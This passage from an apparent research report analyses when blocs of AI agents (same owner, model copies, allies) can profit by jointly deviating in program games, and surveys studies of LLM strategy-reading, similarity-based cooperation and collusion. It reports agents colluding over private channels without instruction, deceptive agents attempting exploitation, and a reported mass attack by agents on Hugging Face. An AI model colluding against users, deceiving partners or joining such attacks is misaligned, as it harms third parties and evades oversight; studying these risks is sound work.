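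No published experiment appears to test whether a program equilibrium survives a joint deviation by a bloc, so the payoff figures below are new calculations, except those with a cited source.

### Owners, copies and allies

A company that owns several agents and collects all their payoffs doesn't care which agent earns the money. It will sacrifice one agent if the others gain more than that agent loses. The right test is therefore whether the bloc can raise its total, just as for a coalition with side payments. In the ring where each program checks only the next one, for instance, two neighbouring agents with a common owner can profit without the side payment that separate owners would need. (The stricter k-resilient standard fits an attacker who has hijacked other people's agents and doesn't bear their losses.)

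Copies of one model may work for different owners and have separate payoffs, but they can recognise each other's code and tend to make the same choices. Coalition-proofness gives little protection against them because it relies on some member leaving a profitable pact, and if copies decide alike, either all of them leave or none does. Strong equilibrium is therefore the safer standard. Copies are weaker as a coalition when a plan needs different roles, because they cannot divide those roles unless they differ in some way, such as in their position in a ring or their instructions.

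Allied owners have different agents, separate payoffs and a pact that may break. Coalition-proof or semi-strong equilibrium is a suitable test for them, as long as it accounts for penalties that the allies write into their programs. If they also sign an enforceable contract to share their payoffs, the test for a single owner should apply instead.

| Bloc | What the members share | A joint deviation is a threat if |
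|---|---|---|
| Agents of one owner | Payoffs | It raises the bloc's total |
| Copies of one model | Code and habits of decision | It benefits every copy |
| Agents of allied owners | An agreement | It benefits every ally, and the pact would hold |

### Small blocs can free-ride and large blocs can bargain

In the five-player dilemma, a bloc's size determines what it can gain. The table shows the bloc's total payoff at m = 0.4 in three situations.

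| Agents in the bloc | All five agents contribute | The bloc keeps and the outsiders contribute | The outsiders keep and the bloc does its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

A bloc of two gains 0.4 by free riding if the outsiders' tests are too weak to detect it. A bloc of four would lose 2.4 by free riding, even if outsiders never reacted, because it has more than 1/m members. An owner of four agents therefore wants all four to contribute, regardless of what the fifth agent does.

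A bloc of four is powerful because it can secure 6.4 without the fifth agent, while the fifth can secure only 1.0 without the bloc. Together they can get 10.0, which leaves 2.6 to bargain over. Any division that gives the bloc at least 6.4 and the fifth agent at least 1.0 is stable, so the fifth agent may end up with anything from 1.0 to 3.6.

The bloc's owner could reach the lower end by submitting programs that contribute only if the fifth agent contributes and also pays the bloc 1.0. The fifth agent's owner could reach the upper end by submitting a program that contributes only in return for a payment of 1.6. In both cases, the side that does badly could not do better by refusing. A stable outcome can therefore be unfair, and a bloc can take most of the gains from cooperation without deviating from it. The bloc's demand works only if its owner cannot replace the programs, since a bloc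 that carried out its threat would earn 4.0 when it could earn 6.4.

Without payments, the fifth agent is much safer. The bloc's total is highest when all four members contribute, so efficient outcomes differ only in how likely the fifth agent is to contribute. The fifth agent gets 2.0 if it always contributes and 2.6 if it never does. The bloc could push it below 2.0 only by keeping some of its own units, which would reduce the bloc's total.

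A wide range of stable divisions also makes it easier for the two sides to end up with none of them. If the bloc demands 9.0 and the fifth agent demands 3.6, and neither side's programs contribute unless their demand is met, no one contributes and the total is only 5.0. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies this kind of failure. In its example, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting, and each insists on its own principal's favourite time because it expects the other to give way. No meeting takes place, although both principals would have preferred a third time to no meeting.

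Their remedy is a program that can renegotiate. It works out what the players' default programs would do against each other. If the result is inefficient and the programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what players believe, each player does no worse by choosing a program that guarantees them at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome.

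If the bloc of four counts as one player and there are no payments, this result would guarantee the fifth agent 2.0 and the bloc 6.4. With payments, the result doesn't usefully protect the fifth agent, because some efficient divisions leave that agent with 1.0 or less.

### When agents treat each partner separately

A contribution to a public good benefits everyone, so a bloc cannot reserve it for its members. In many other dealings, such as trading, sharing data or answering requests, an agent can treat each partner differently.

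Suppose each of five agents plays a separate Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other four. Two agents that cooperate get 3 each, and two that defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If everyone cooperates, each agent earns 12.

Now suppose a bloc's members cooperate with each other and defect against outsiders, while the outsiders cooperate with each other. The table shows each agent's payoff if the outsiders detect the bloc and defect against it, and if they do not.

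| Agents in the bloc | Each member, if detected | Each member, if undetected | Each outsider, if it detects the bloc | Each outsider, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 0 |

A bloc of three earns 16 per member if the outsiders don't detect it and 8 if they do, compared with 12 under general cooperation. An undetected bloc of any size gains, unlike in the public good game, where blocs above a certain size were unprofitable. Each member gets 5 from every outsider who doesn't detect the bloc and 1 from every outsider who does, instead of the 3 from general cooperation. The bloc therefore loses on average if each outsider detects it more than half the time.

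Punishment is also easier than in the public-goods dilemma. An outsider that detects the bloc gets 1 from each member by defecting and nothing by cooperating, so it has no incentive to relent. It can also keep cooperating with the other outsiders. If every agent's program cooperates only with partners whose text matches its own, cooperation by all is a strong equilibrium. This holds even with side payments, because two deviators can get a combined total of at most 6 from their game with each other, and each gets at most 1 from every outsider.

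A looser test has to check how a partner treats the agent running the test. Checking only that the partner cooperates with copies of itself is not enough, because every member of an exclusive bloc does that.

### Language models that read each other's strategies

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an experiment that includes rules of both kinds. Each player submits a short strategy in ordinary English instead of a program. In each round, one strategy acts as dictator and either splits a sum equally with another or keeps all of it. A language model reads both texts and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. In the main tournament, each of nine strategies faced every strategy, including itself, in both roles.

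A strategy called Universalizability shares with any strategy whose copies would cooperate with each other. In the tournament, it shared with every strategy except the one that always takes. The tournament contained no exclusive blocs, but Universalizability's rule would require it to share with one. Mirror, the strategy that came first, shares only with strategies that would share with it, so it would not share with an exclusive bloc.

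A strategy called Cooperation coalition came second. It refuses to share with defectors and with anyone who is generous to defectors. It shared with only three of the nine strategies (Mirror, one other conditional cooperator and itself), but seven shared with it. Another strategy, Chivalry, treats others as they would treat an unconditional cooperator. Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional cooperators, so Chivalry took from it, and it took from Chivalry in return. Two agents that both favour conditional cooperation can therefore still defect against each other because they disagree about whom to punish.

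The tournament does not show how such strategies would perform against a real bloc, because Glass banned secret handshakes between strategies and every decision involved one dictator and one recipient. Cooperation coalition is a rule that a single player can follow, not a group that acts together against a third party.

Outsiders also need to read programs accurately. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested how well language models do this, using 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% with all the names in the code scrambled. Models made more mistakes with programs that act at random.

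These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But even a small error rate matters when the programs' judgments must be unanimous. Suppose each program in the five-player dilemma uses a reader that judges both cooperators and defectors correctly 88% of the time. If all five programs are honest and the errors are independent, all 20 judgments are correct only 8% of the time. If the readers are copies that make the same mistakes, everyone is judged correctly 53% of the time, but a defector that fools one reader fools all of them. It would succeed 12% of the time and earn 1.19 on average, still less than the 2.0 from contributing.

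In the same study, pairs of agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs and revised them after seeing the results, for ten rounds. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents attempted more exploitation but did not substantially outperform their opponents. The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round. After that, the agents relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds.

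All these games had two players, so no pair could act against a third. The study leaves games with more players to future work, including the case where two agents team up to outcompete another.

Members of a bloc may also know more about each other than outsiders know about them. This could matter because a small increase in what programs knew about each other could lead them to cooperate in two-player simulations by Duclaux and colleagues. When programs required 80% confidence that an opponent was a suitable partner, and their information removed 47% of the uncertainty about that opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it.

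If a similar threshold applies in larger groups, agents from one company could know enough to cooperate with each other but not with anyone else. The exact threshold would differ, since the one in the simulation depends on its eight programs and how cautious they are.

### Copies that expect to act alike

Copies may cooperate even without reading each other's code, if each expects the others to decide as it does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) models this with a number b between 0 and 1. When an agent considers switching to another strategy, it assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b. A shared strategy is an equilibrium if, on that assumption, no agent expects to gain by switching. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b = 0, and when b = 1 the agents choose whichever shared strategy is best for all of them.

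In the five-player dilemma without programs, an agent that stops contributing gains 0.6 itself but loses 0.4 for each other agent that stops too. Its expected gain is

0.6 − 4 × 0.4b = 0.6 − 1.6b,

so full contribution is an equilibrium if b is at least 0.375.

The result is different if only some of the agents are copies. Suppose the copies in a bloc are certain to act alike, and the outsiders' choices don't depend on what the bloc does. The copies then behave like a single owner's agents, even if they have different owners, so the limit of 1/m applies again. A bloc of two does better by keeping, and a bloc of three or more does better by contributing.

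This way of reasoning is controversial. According to causal decision theory, an agent that cannot influence the others' choices should treat them as fixed, and keeping is then always better. Under evidential decision theory, the agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do.

Kundu and colleagues tested how language models reason about this by telling nine of them how similar they were to their opponent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff, not the common good.

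The effect was much weaker in a public-goods game with more than two players. This fits the paper's limit on how much each player can lose compared with the best shared strategy. With n players, the limit is (1 − bⁿ⁻¹) times the range of possible payoffs. At b = 0.95, this is 5% of the range with two players but 19% with five, so a larger group needs greater similarity for the same guarantee.

The models were poor at judging which agents belonged in a bloc with them. Some cooperated more when they received a high similarity score, even though the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. When models rated their similarity to others from the others' answers and reasoning, they gave high scores even where the answers often disagreed. An agent may therefore treat another as part of its bloc when the two would not act alike.

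These experiments show that similarity can produce cooperation without an agreement, but nobody tested whether a similar subgroup would cooperate internally while exploiting the rest. The agents also saw a score instead of each other's programs. Kundu and colleagues do warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

### Forming groups and colluding

Other experiments study groups more directly, but their programs don't read each other. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had agents based on GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3 sort themselves into groups in 2,400 episodes. Each group's value depended on its best member's skill in each area, minus a penalty that grew with the group's size, and the members shared this value equally.

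A result counted as stable if no single agent preferred to move to another group. Results were stable in 41.8% of cases with ordinary prompts, 58.4% when the agents reasoned step by step, and 73.2% when a prompt led them through a structured comparison of the possible groups.

These figures do not measure resistance to joint deviations. Guo and colleagues define a test for them but concentrate on deviations by a single agent, which are easier to check. The models are also several generations old.

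Their worked example also casts doubt on how much the agents had to gain from forming groups. It gives a pair of agents a value of 0.21 and a group of three a value of 0.07. By the same formula, each of the three would have at least 0.30 alone, so none has a reason to join the others.

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examine collusion in teams that are supposed to pursue a common goal. They gave two members of a team a private channel and compared the team's results with what full cooperation would have achieved. A separate language model checked the messages for signs of collusion. Most of the nineteen models tested showed some tendency to collude without being told to.

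Agents also often planned to collude and then chose actions that did not carry out the plan, so messages alone are weak evidence that a coalition will hold together. The members may have coordinated badly rather than been tempted to defect.

The outsiders in these teams had no programs that committed them to punish a deviation. The experiments are therefore evidence that pairs of agents may try to collude, but they do not test which conditional programs would deter them. In a program game, a pair's inclination to collude matters only if the pair could gain by colluding against the outsiders' programs.

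Most of the experiments above study pairs, but much larger groups have also acted together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have neglected the risks that arise when AI systems interact. They classify risks that appear only with several agents, or that become much harder to handle or different in kind when several agents are involved. They also explain why making each agent safe by itself may not be enough. But one cannot tell from a classification how likely a bloc is to form, or whether a given set of programs would withstand one.

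### Where real agents differ from the model

Program games assume that a submitted program reveals what it will do. A neural network's weights also determine its behaviour, but nobody can reliably tell from them how an agent will treat a particular partner. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their simple programs and language models. They expect research on how networks work internally to help close it by identifying features that other agents can use to predict a model's behaviour.

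Agents could instead submit ordinary code written by a language model, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. Others can then inspect that code, but it binds the agent only in decisions the code makes. If the model can also act directly, the code is only part of the agent's strategy.

DiGiovanni and colleagues list further assumptions common in research on program games: that players can read each other's source code exactly, can check whether it follows a particular template, and agree to take part in the program game at all. An owner who benefits from secrecy may refuse to disclose anything. The other agents' programs can treat a missing program like a failed test, but they then lose the chance to cooperate with owners who have legitimate reasons for privacy.

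Ownership may also be hidden, even from someone who can read the code. If nobody knows who owns what, the safest approach is to test whether any coalition could raise its members' total payoff. A deviation that benefits every member must also raise their total, so an outcome that passes this test is safe against owners, copies and allies.

Five unanimity programs pass this test in both of this section's dilemmas. But the test rejects some outcomes that would last between truly separate owners, such as the one in which two named players keep. It also doesn't cover an attacker who controls agents but ignores their losses.

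Finally, AI systems change. Two agents are exact copies only if they have the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Kundu and colleagues consider this rare in practice. An update can split a bloc of copies or make honest agents fail each other's text comparisons. Tests of behaviour may still work after an update, but their results apply only to the version tested. If an owner replaces an agent after the others have read it but before it acts, even an accurate reading describes a program no longer in the game.
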